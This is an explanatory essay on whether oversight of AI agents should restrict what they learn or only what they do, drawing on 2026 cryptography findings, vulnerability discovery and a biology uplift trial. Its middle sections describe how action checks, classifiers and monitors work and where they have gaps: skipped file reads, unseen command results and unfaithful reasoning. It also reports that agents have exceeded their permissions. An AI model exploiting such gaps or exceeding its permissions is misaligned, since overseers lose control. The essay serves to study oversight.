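# Should oversight gate what an AI agent learns, or only what it does?

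## What is the difference between gating what an agent learns and gating what it does?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as web search, program code or laboratory equipment. For example, an agent told to "find out why our website is slow" might read the server logs, then write and test a repair. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents do such work "with little to no human oversight". Some agents now do research in fields such as cryptography. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use the name only for a system that itself picks the next action within some stage of research, such as reviewing literature or running experiments, which excludes a model that a human prompts at every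 step.

In public debate, "oversight" broadly means everything people do to keep an AI system within bounds. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead separates "control" from "oversight". Control covers measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, while oversight covers policy and later review, which detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. The broad sense is good enough for most purposes, but the distinction matters because a person who spots trouble in time still needs a way to stop it.

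Oversight can take two forms. An action check reviews, blocks or logs what an agent does, regardless of what it knows. A learning gate limits what an agent may read, investigate and keep, and what its developers may train it on. An archivist faces a similar choice between searching bags at the exit and locking some of the shelves.

Current guidance focuses mostly on gating what agents do rather than what they learn. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents that pairs ten hazards with remedies such as narrower tool permissions, verifiable identities, tamper-evident logs, kill switches and human approval of high-stakes steps. Memory appears in one of these pairings, as something to validate in case someone has corrupted it. The companion report limits its controls to agents that are "compromised, misused, or malfunctioning", which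 leaves out an agent that learns something dangerous while doing honest, competent work.

In a harmless case of that kind, a company asks an agent to speed up its payment software. While reading the code to find the slow parts, the agent notices that a missing check lets any logged-in customer open other customers' accounts. The agent has done nothing wrong, but it now has information a thief would pay for.

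### Where an agent's knowledge sits

*UnUnlearning* (2024), a paper on the limits of deleting knowledge from AI models, defines knowledge as information available to the model. For an agent, that information can be in four places.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers inside a model that training sets | Whatever the model retained from its training data | As long as any copy of the model exists | The developer, a thief who gets the file, or anyone at all if the developer publishes the weights |
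| Context: the text a model has before it while it works | Instructions, retrieved pages, results from tools | Usually until the task ends | Whoever runs the agent or stores its logs |
| Agent memory: notes and files that an agent keeps between sessions | Preferences, summaries, lessons, reusable procedures | Until someone deletes it | The operator, and any other agent that shares the store |
| Reports and files that others read | Findings, code, messages, tickets | Indefinitely | Every reader |

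The payment agent uses most of these at once. Its general knowledge of how programmers forget access checks comes from its weights, the company's code is in its context, and its finding may end up in a note or a message.

Weights are the hardest of the four to inspect, because nobody can open the file and look up a fact. Knowledge can also spread from them through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Someone can then get some of the teacher's knowledge without access to its weights.

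*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep rewriting their own memory and procedures, warns that context is less safe than its short life suggests, because text present for a single step can still trigger an action nobody can undo. Text can also spread beyond the place it was first stored. The survey describes a study in which a poisoned entry in one agent's private memory passed into a shared memory, where agents that had never met the original attack reused it. Deleting the original entry does not remove a search index, procedure or shared file derived from it, and the 683 papers reviewed contain little evidence that anyone can repair these. Much of that work concerns content planted by an attacker, but a true finding, like the flaw in the payment software, could spread by the same routes.

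Who can gate information also depends on where it is held. Only the developer can gate what goes into the weights, typically long before anyone knows what job the agent will do. The company that runs the agent can gate its context and memory. Nobody can gate a report once it has left the company.

### Being taught, reading, and working it out

An agent can learn a fact from the documents its developers trained it on, by reading it in a file, web page or database during a task, or by working it out. Engineers often build systems that draw on outside sources while composing an answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

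The payment flaw belongs to this last kind. The agent found it by combining general knowledge with the company's code. No textbook in the training data mentions this company's software, and no file in the code says that customers can open each other's accounts. Since nobody had written the finding down, the company could only have withheld the general knowledge or the code.

A model can also work out facts during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can piece together a fact that its training documents only hint at. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other, known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use that to answer further questions, with no worked examples in its context and no step-by-step reasoning. Other models saw only the results of individual coin flips and could say whether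 the coin was biased. These are toy problems, and the model had already read about Paris by name many times, so the result falls well short of reconstructing a censored field of science. But it does show that removing explicit statements of a fact from the training data does not always prevent a model from learning it.

*UnUnlearning* makes the corresponding argument for a finished model. Even if a developer has removed every trace of some forbidden item, a user who describes it by its properties, under another name, may still get the model to derive the rest from the ordinary science it retains. The paper supports this argument with an illustration, not a measurement. If the argument is right, unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows certain knowledge) can at best make the model as ignorant as one that never saw the material, and even that model might work it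 out.

It is often hard to tell from outside which route an agent took, so an investigator would need the record of what it read and did. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### What makes knowledge dangerous

Dangerous knowledge is true information that would materially help someone cause serious harm. The word "materially" is needed because nearly all information helps a little, as a street map helps a burglar. Much dangerous knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The payment flaw is an especially clear example, since the programmer who repairs it and the thief who exploits it need the same facts.

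The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", where an "agent" is anyone who acts, human or not. He excludes false information, so an AI agent that reports a nonexistent flaw causes a different kind of problem. Because he includes information that might spread, the definition also covers a finding in an agent's notes that no one has read yet.

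A few of the many types of information hazard Bostrom lists apply to agents. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the exact line of flawed code and the request that exploits it. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without help, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to create one. An example might be "Payment systems built this way tend to omit the account check." An enemy hazard arises when an adversary gets information and becomes stronger by using it. A knowing-too-much hazard falls on the holder, whose knowledge makes them a target. By extension, an agent whose memory holds details of many unrepaired flaws is a target for theft.

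Another risk is the attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. An adversary has many avenues to search, and learning which ones are promising saves effort. This hazard is a reason both for and against gating what an agent learns. A detailed list of topics that an agent must never read would itself show adversaries where to look, and Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because they suggest that the secret has value.

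His paper catalogues these harms, but he declines to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Classifying a piece of knowledge as an information hazard therefore does not settle whether an agent should go without it.

### "It could not have done this" and "it would have been stopped"

In several industries, engineers write a safety case before they run a system. This is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to do serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies this practice to AI and sorts the arguments into four types, which are inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Trustworthiness arguments rely on the system's reliable good behaviour, and deference arguments rely on the judgment of other AI systems. Roughly, a learning gate can support an inability argument, and an action check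 can support a control argument.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system could not cause a particular harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support this claim, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not cause it. The system has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, in this case aimed at making it succeed. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden ability, that the red team is about as inventive as real adversaries, and that the system will remain incapable as it learns or changes in use. For an agent that reads and remembers, this last condition is the weakest part of the argument,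 because a test only shows what the agent could do when it was tested.

In a control argument, the developer describes a set of restrictions and argues that neither the users nor the system can get round them. The system may well have the knowledge to cause harm, but the restrictions would prevent it from happening. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a system could develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had free use of the internet, but monitoring prevents it from doing so.

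Gating what an agent learns and gating what it does fail in different ways. If a thief copies the weights to another server, the agent still lacks whatever it never learned, but the monitors on its actions are left behind. However, a single document in the agent's context may be enough to teach it what it lacked, while a good monitor works just as well after the agent has read the document.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) forecast that developers would at first argue that their systems were safe because they were unable to cause harm, and would need a different main argument once those systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. That forecast concerned general capability. Gating what an agent learns supports a narrower claim, that a very capable agent lacks one particular body of knowledge, and this claim holds only if the agent can't work out the missing knowledge for itself.

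### The payment software, stage by stage

Before the agent exists, its developer chooses the training data. Data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, is a learning gate. There are no actions to check yet. Filtering would suit this case badly, because an agent that has never seen an access flaw is likely to write some.

Next the company grants access. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes as limiting an agent's capabilities to the minimum necessary for its current task. The institute presents this as a limit on action, but it also limits what the agent can read. If the company had shared only the code that processes payments, the agent might never have seen the account pages or the flaw in them. It might also have failed at the job if the slow part was in those pages.

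Then the agent reads, and a monitor can log or refuse each file it opens. But if the agent notices a security flaw, that happens inside the model, between tool calls, where an action check has nothing to intercept. Some developers monitor the model's written reasoning to detect this, though the Singapore institute cites Anthropic's finding that such reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind it. A learning gate can't intercept the noticing either. It could have acted earlier, by limiting access, or it can act just afterwards, through a rule that the agent stops and hands over to a person when it comes across a flaw.

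Suppose there is no such rule. To make sure, the agent writes a test that logs in as one invented customer and asks for another's records. The test is an action, so the company can require approval for it. If the company refused, the agent would still only suspect that the rule is missing, so the same decision also gates what the agent learns.

The agent saves a note for its next session. As an action, this is a small, ordinary file write, so only a rule about content would address it. The company could bar notes on unrepaired flaws or make them expire. It would need a similar rule for the session's logs, because a developer who later fine-tunes a model on them may move the finding into the model's weights.

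Finally, the agent reports the flaw. The best outcome is a private message to the company's security staff, whereas the same words in a public code repository would help thieves. An action check is most useful here, provided it holds the message until a person has read it. Checking afterwards is much less useful because, as Manheim and Homewood observe, review after the event depends on being able to reverse the harm. They give the example of a bank that catches a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. The company might recover stolen money that way, but it could not make a reader forget the flaw. It can repair the software, which makes the knowledge nearly useless, but some dangerous knowledge has no such remedy.

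Several of these controls are hard to classify as one or the other. A web search is an action, but the agent also learns from the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, and gives limited internet access as an example, but an agent without internet access can't read anything online either. OpenAI turns network access off by default for its Codex programming agents, which restricts both what they can do and what they can learn. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning as an example of a control argument, alongside isolation and monitoring, although it changes the model's knowledge. When an agent writes a report, it is acting, but anyone who reads the report, including another agent, learns from it.

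The difference is the reason for the decision. A company that blocks an agent's search because the query would reveal customer data is gating an action. It is gating learning if it blocks the same search because of what the answer would teach the agent, and someone then has to judge how dangerous the answer is before the agent has seen it.

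## Do research agents acquire dangerous knowledge that nobody asked for?

The payment agent is hypothetical, but in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed a real case of an AI system producing dangerous knowledge. Unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and have kept the details secret. They had partly asked for these findings, since both deliberately test their models' cryptographic skill. Much of the commentary at the time confused two separate discoveries, so it is easier to see how far the companies had asked for them by taking the events in order.

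The worry centred on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Its security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular problem, but Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that it is still unknown how hard that problem is. A fast solution to the right problem is therefore a means of attack, even if whoever finds it has never looked at anyone's software.

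RSA and elliptic curves are the main methods used for this today. A large enough quantum computer would break both. None exists yet, but NIST, the US standards body, has already published "post-quantum" replacements. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### The October release and the lattice papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems, all from an unreleased model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were uneasy about what further advances might turn up. *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026) quoted an expert at Johns Hopkins University: "We might lose public key cryptography." The fear was more about future results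 than the ones released. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of anything in the release.

Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that, by late November, there were rumours that AI companies held results too dangerous to publish. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thinks a lot of the early talk came from people misreading Aaronson, who had written that the companies were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells". Some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken.

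On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal research version of its Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems. The same line of research produced both a theoretical attack and reasons for confidence in those systems, so a ban on the whole topic would have prevented both.

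Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers beforehand. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title, which kept the title secret but would let him prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that someone then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Specialists could tell roughly what the result was from the title alone.

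These papers are not the findings that alarmed the government. Those were still secret.

### An order not to ask

On the day the lattice papers came out, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography (*OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*).

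Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports further details secondhand. Chen told staff to "tread carefully" and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He told them not to ask the models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research, and the subjects he named included lattices. OpenAI continued some of its cryptography work and reportedly moved its research on breaking encryption to a need-to-know basis. The company has not confirmed any of this or released the message.

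If the reports are right, this was a learning gate. It stops most of the staff from putting the question to the model. Such a gate is difficult to apply because somebody has to recognise a dangerous problem before anyone has solved it, and the word "might" leaves a great deal to judgment. Lattices turn up all over pure mathematics, so a researcher who asks a model about them may have no interest in encryption.

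Another objection is that someone else may find a weakness first. OpenAI has released models that outsiders can download and run themselves. An outsider who used one to find a weakness would decide alone whether to report it privately or post it publicly.

### What the government and the companies disclosed

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of the government's classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, explaining that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the algorithms. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon,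 Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly backed the call to move faster.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

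Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement on December 5, after the Financial Times had identified the two companies. According to the statement, researchers at each company had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

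To contain the knowledge, they say they have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to commercial and internal ones so that these models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Guarding the models makes sense even if they were never trained on the findings. A model that worked out a weakness once can probably do it again, so someone who stole the weights might not need the report.

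Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had identified the standards involved or revealed whether the findings break them outright or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The public also doesn't know whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. The dates are secret too, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chen's order was a precaution or a reaction to something OpenAI had already found.

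People tried to guess the weakness anyway. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded from the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less confident in reading the same list, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already left those curves out. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it. The episode still illustrates Bostrom's attention hazard, because the government could hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at where the weakness was.

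The secrecy also had a downside for defenders. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote that, as he understood it, the people who knew were sworn to secrecy, and that NIST's only statement named no algorithms. He feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

The remedy is for everyone to move to the new standards, but this is slow. American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. Some devices have cryptography built into firmware that is hard to update, so their owners may have to replace the hardware. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later,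 and no upgrade will protect what they have already copied.

### Was anyone looking?

The companies did ask for this knowledge, at least in a general way. In their joint statement, they say they test their models' cryptographic capabilities to learn what the models can do before release, and because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. That rules out the simplest case, in which an agent stumbles on a way to break encryption while working on something unrelated.

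The companies have not described the prompts or how much of the work people did, so it is unclear how specific the request was. A researcher might have asked a model to attack one particular algorithm, or given it a list of open problems and let it choose. If the model chose the line of attack itself, the company asked for a measurement and also got an attack it had not specifically requested.

Creating dangerous knowledge may be hard to avoid with very capable models. In most tests of dangerous skills, the examiner already knows the answer and checks whether the model does too. That isn't possible when the skill is discovering something new. The most direct way to show that a model can find an unknown weakness in cryptography is to have it find one, and then the examiner knows the weakness as well. A developer that tests for this ability as a safety measure will therefore sometimes create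 the knowledge it was worried about.

The companies think this is worth it. They call such testing best practice in cryptography, where people come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson reads this as a reply to people who want to bar American AI companies from cryptographic research. The argument seems slightly at odds with Chen's order, but the two are compatible if a small cleared group keeps looking while everyone else stays away. The argument is strong if others are close to making the same discoveries. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others may be close, but more evidence is needed on how readily they could repeat the work.

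### Flaws in software

The data on software vulnerabilities are much better. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Staff had given the model the code and ordinary analysis tools, without special instructions on how to use them. People checked the flaws before reporting them to the volunteers who maintain the projects. In March the company reported that the same model had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity and fixed most of them in a single release.

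In April Anthropic announced that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave access to a group of companies and open-source maintainers so they could fix the flaws first. Because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, Anthropic described only a few and published hashes for some of the others. A hash had given away the title of the lattice paper, but a long technical document is far harder to guess from its hash than a title is.

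Outside researchers have also found security flaws using released models. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP. An estimated 70% of the web runs on this programming language. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaws separately. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on October 21, and some organisations took their sites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged. Chen reportedly told his staff that a break in cryptography could do even more damage.

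In all of these cases somebody asked a model to find flaws in code, so the findings were requested. But Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer that makes a model better at programming therefore also makes it better at attacking software, and only finds out how good it is by testing.

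### Chemistry and biology

The best-known example from chemistry was also deliberate. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a small drug company's software that invented new molecules and scored them, penalising any that looked toxic. For a conference on threats from new technology, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxicity. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

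The team made none of these substances, and its figures were predictions. Nobody could tell from a list of 40,000 candidates which ones would work, and making a nerve agent is much harder than drawing its structure. The company had built its toxicity model to keep drugs safe, and had never considered what else the model could be used for until the invitation came. The experiment shows only that, as with the software flaws, ordinary work had produced the ability, and it took one human decision to turn it into dangerous findings.

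In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They too were looking for a weakness in order to fix it. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, then checked whether the screening software that DNA suppliers rely on would still recognise them. The software missed many. Before publishing, the team worked privately with the software's makers on a repair, but the improved tools still missed about 3% of the designs that looked most likely to function.

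The most recent clear accident dates from 2001 and involved human researchers. An Australian team was trying to make mice infertile as a form of pest control, using a modified mousepox virus, but the virus killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated. The researchers hadn't been looking for a deadlier virus, and the result worried people because mousepox is related to smallpox. Two other scientists argued in a published reply that the outcome could have been predicted from earlier work. If they were right, a careful reviewer might have caught it in advance, which is the hope behind any gate on what a human or AI researcher may investigate. But such predictions are much easier to make afterwards.

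### How often does it happen?

None of these cases shows how often agents learn dangerous things unprompted. To estimate that, someone would have to take many ordinary research tasks, with no instruction to look for anything harmful, and count how often the agent learned something dangerous. The vulnerability figures measure how often a model finds flaws when told to find them, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would come across dangerous knowledge by chance.

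OpenAI's October release comes closer, since it covered mathematics in general. Zvi reported at the time, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Aaronson's remark suggests that none of the 372 published results is dangerous. If they were a random sample of what such a model finds, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) would then put the true rate of dangerous results below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and a result that broke something important is the kind of result it would have left out.

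The same bias affects the whole public record, in both directions. Companies keep some dangerous findings secret, so outsiders undercount them. Journalists write about alarming findings and ignore the thousands of tasks in which nothing happened. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many of its cryptographic tests found nothing.

Even a very low rate could matter, because agents handle so many tasks. If one task in a million produced something dangerous, a company whose agents handled ten million tasks a day would have ten dangerous findings a day, and most might sit unread in a log. These numbers are invented, but they show why a handful of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is small.

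In the AI examples with enough detail to judge, the systems developed dangerous abilities that nobody had asked for, but made their dangerous findings after a person had given them a target. The cryptographic findings probably fit this pattern too, though the companies would have to release more detail for anyone to be sure. An order like Chen's could prevent such findings, since it applies to the people who choose the targets. It would do much less to stop an agent from noticing a flaw while speeding up payment software, and nobody has yet published a count of such cases.

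## How far can checks on an agent's actions contain what it knows?

If agents will sometimes learn dangerous things by accident, one response is to let them learn but control what they do with the knowledge. Companies already have many of the checks on actions that this requires, because they need them to prevent ordinary accidents such as deleted files.

### How the checks work

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful example because the company has published the design of its checks and some of their error rates. Permissions are rules about which tools the agent may use and which files it may access. A sandbox cuts the agent off from the rest of the machine and often from the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious because somebody has to configure each new capability. It also describes how any task that needs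 the network breaks the isolation.

Neither of these can detect when a permitted command is a bad idea, so a reviewer checks risky steps before they run. Until recently the reviewer was usually the user, who clicked to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. To see how carefully people read them, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and only about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts did. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap between them and the classifier is very large.

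Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

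The classifier's design leaves a gap in oversight of what the agent learns. It skips file reads and text searches, because they can't change anything, and it also skips edits to files inside the project folder. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so that malicious text on a web page can't influence it. A separate scan checks incoming text for planted instructions, but not for dangerous facts. The payment agent could therefore read the flawed code and save its note without either check flagging it.

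Logs record what an agent did so that a person or another model can review it. OpenAI reviews its own coding agents this way. IT Brief Australia reported that in five months the company's monitor had covered tens of millions of runs, of which about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts and none triggered the most serious kind. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but there is no way to tell from this how many incidents both missed.

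Deployed agents have sometimes exceeded their permissions.

### What human review requires

People still have to decide what to do when an automatic check raises an alarm, and they are the only check on problems that no rule anticipated. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents carry out ordinary analysis. They concluded that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small error grows. Most of the products they saw were designed mainly to let people step in, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

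In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. When the scientists reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average.

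The lead researcher relied on simple plots to spot errors of this kind. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can still look plausible when an agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen if the agent overlooks that some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

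These scientists designed the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be and had time to investigate. Most users have none of these advantages. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking the work would have had to read 7,230 words.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to review for than the mistakes covered in the fieldwork. A reviewer who skims the payment agent's log might see only a routine line about account pages. A reviewer who understands the line learns about the flaw, as does anyone else with access to the log, so careful review also spreads the finding.

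Passi and Singh recommend deliberate friction, meaning chosen points where work stops until a person has reviewed it. Anthropic's data offer some support for choosing only a few such points. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run individual steps. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than caution, but people do seem to read plans before approving them.

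### The case for checking only actions

Knowledge leads to harm only when someone acts on it. If a check could stop every harmful act, it wouldn't matter what the agent knew, or whether it had been taught it, read it or worked it out. Nobody would need to predict which facts will turn out to be dangerous, which is the hardest part of building a gate on what an agent learns.

Defenders also need much of the same knowledge as attackers, as with the payment flaw. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the ways AI can improve biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threat it poses. An agent denied knowledge of a subject is less useful to everyone it works for, most of whom mean no harm.

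Actions are also easier to observe than knowledge. A command is text, so a monitor can record it, compare it with a rule and block it. Anthropic can therefore measure how many dangerous commands its classifier blocks, but nobody can look up what a model's weights contain. A company can also tighten a rule about actions in an afternoon, without retraining the model.

Some evidence comes from real use. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request, blocked by Anthropic's systems, for help with a grant application for research into making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, finds it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted every case in its report.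 However, a company can only report the misuse it detected, so the report doesn't show how much Anthropic missed.

The grant application also shows that an action can be as ambiguous as the knowledge behind it. Anthropic acknowledged that the research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The company blocked the request without having to establish which the applicant wanted. If the applicant wanted better vaccines, the check stopped useful work, just as a restriction on what the agent learns would have.

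### From knowing to doing

Checking only actions is safer when dangerous knowledge is hard to act on, because there are more steps at which someone can fail or be stopped. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. Of the 153 participants, who had very little laboratory experience, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

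Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in technique. Three core tasks together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group.

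The strongest support for action checks comes from the combined results of the two groups. Of the 153 people given internet access, a working laboratory and eight weeks, 144 failed. Information alone was not enough for most of them, even though they did not have to obtain materials or set up the laboratory.

The comparison between the groups is much less conclusive. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. Both groups could read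 the open internet, so the trial measured what a model adds to public information and can't show what withholding that information would achieve.

In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a co-author points out that the trial tested only whether novices could do established laboratory work. A trained team looking for something new might benefit far more, and nobody has run a comparable trial with one. Real users may also have more time to learn how to get good help from a model. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. They apparently expect other obstacles to remain even for people who have mastered the laboratory work.

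### How strong a barrier is inexperience?

Many people explain the trial's result by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. Scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think tacit knowledge is a poor safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They contend that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

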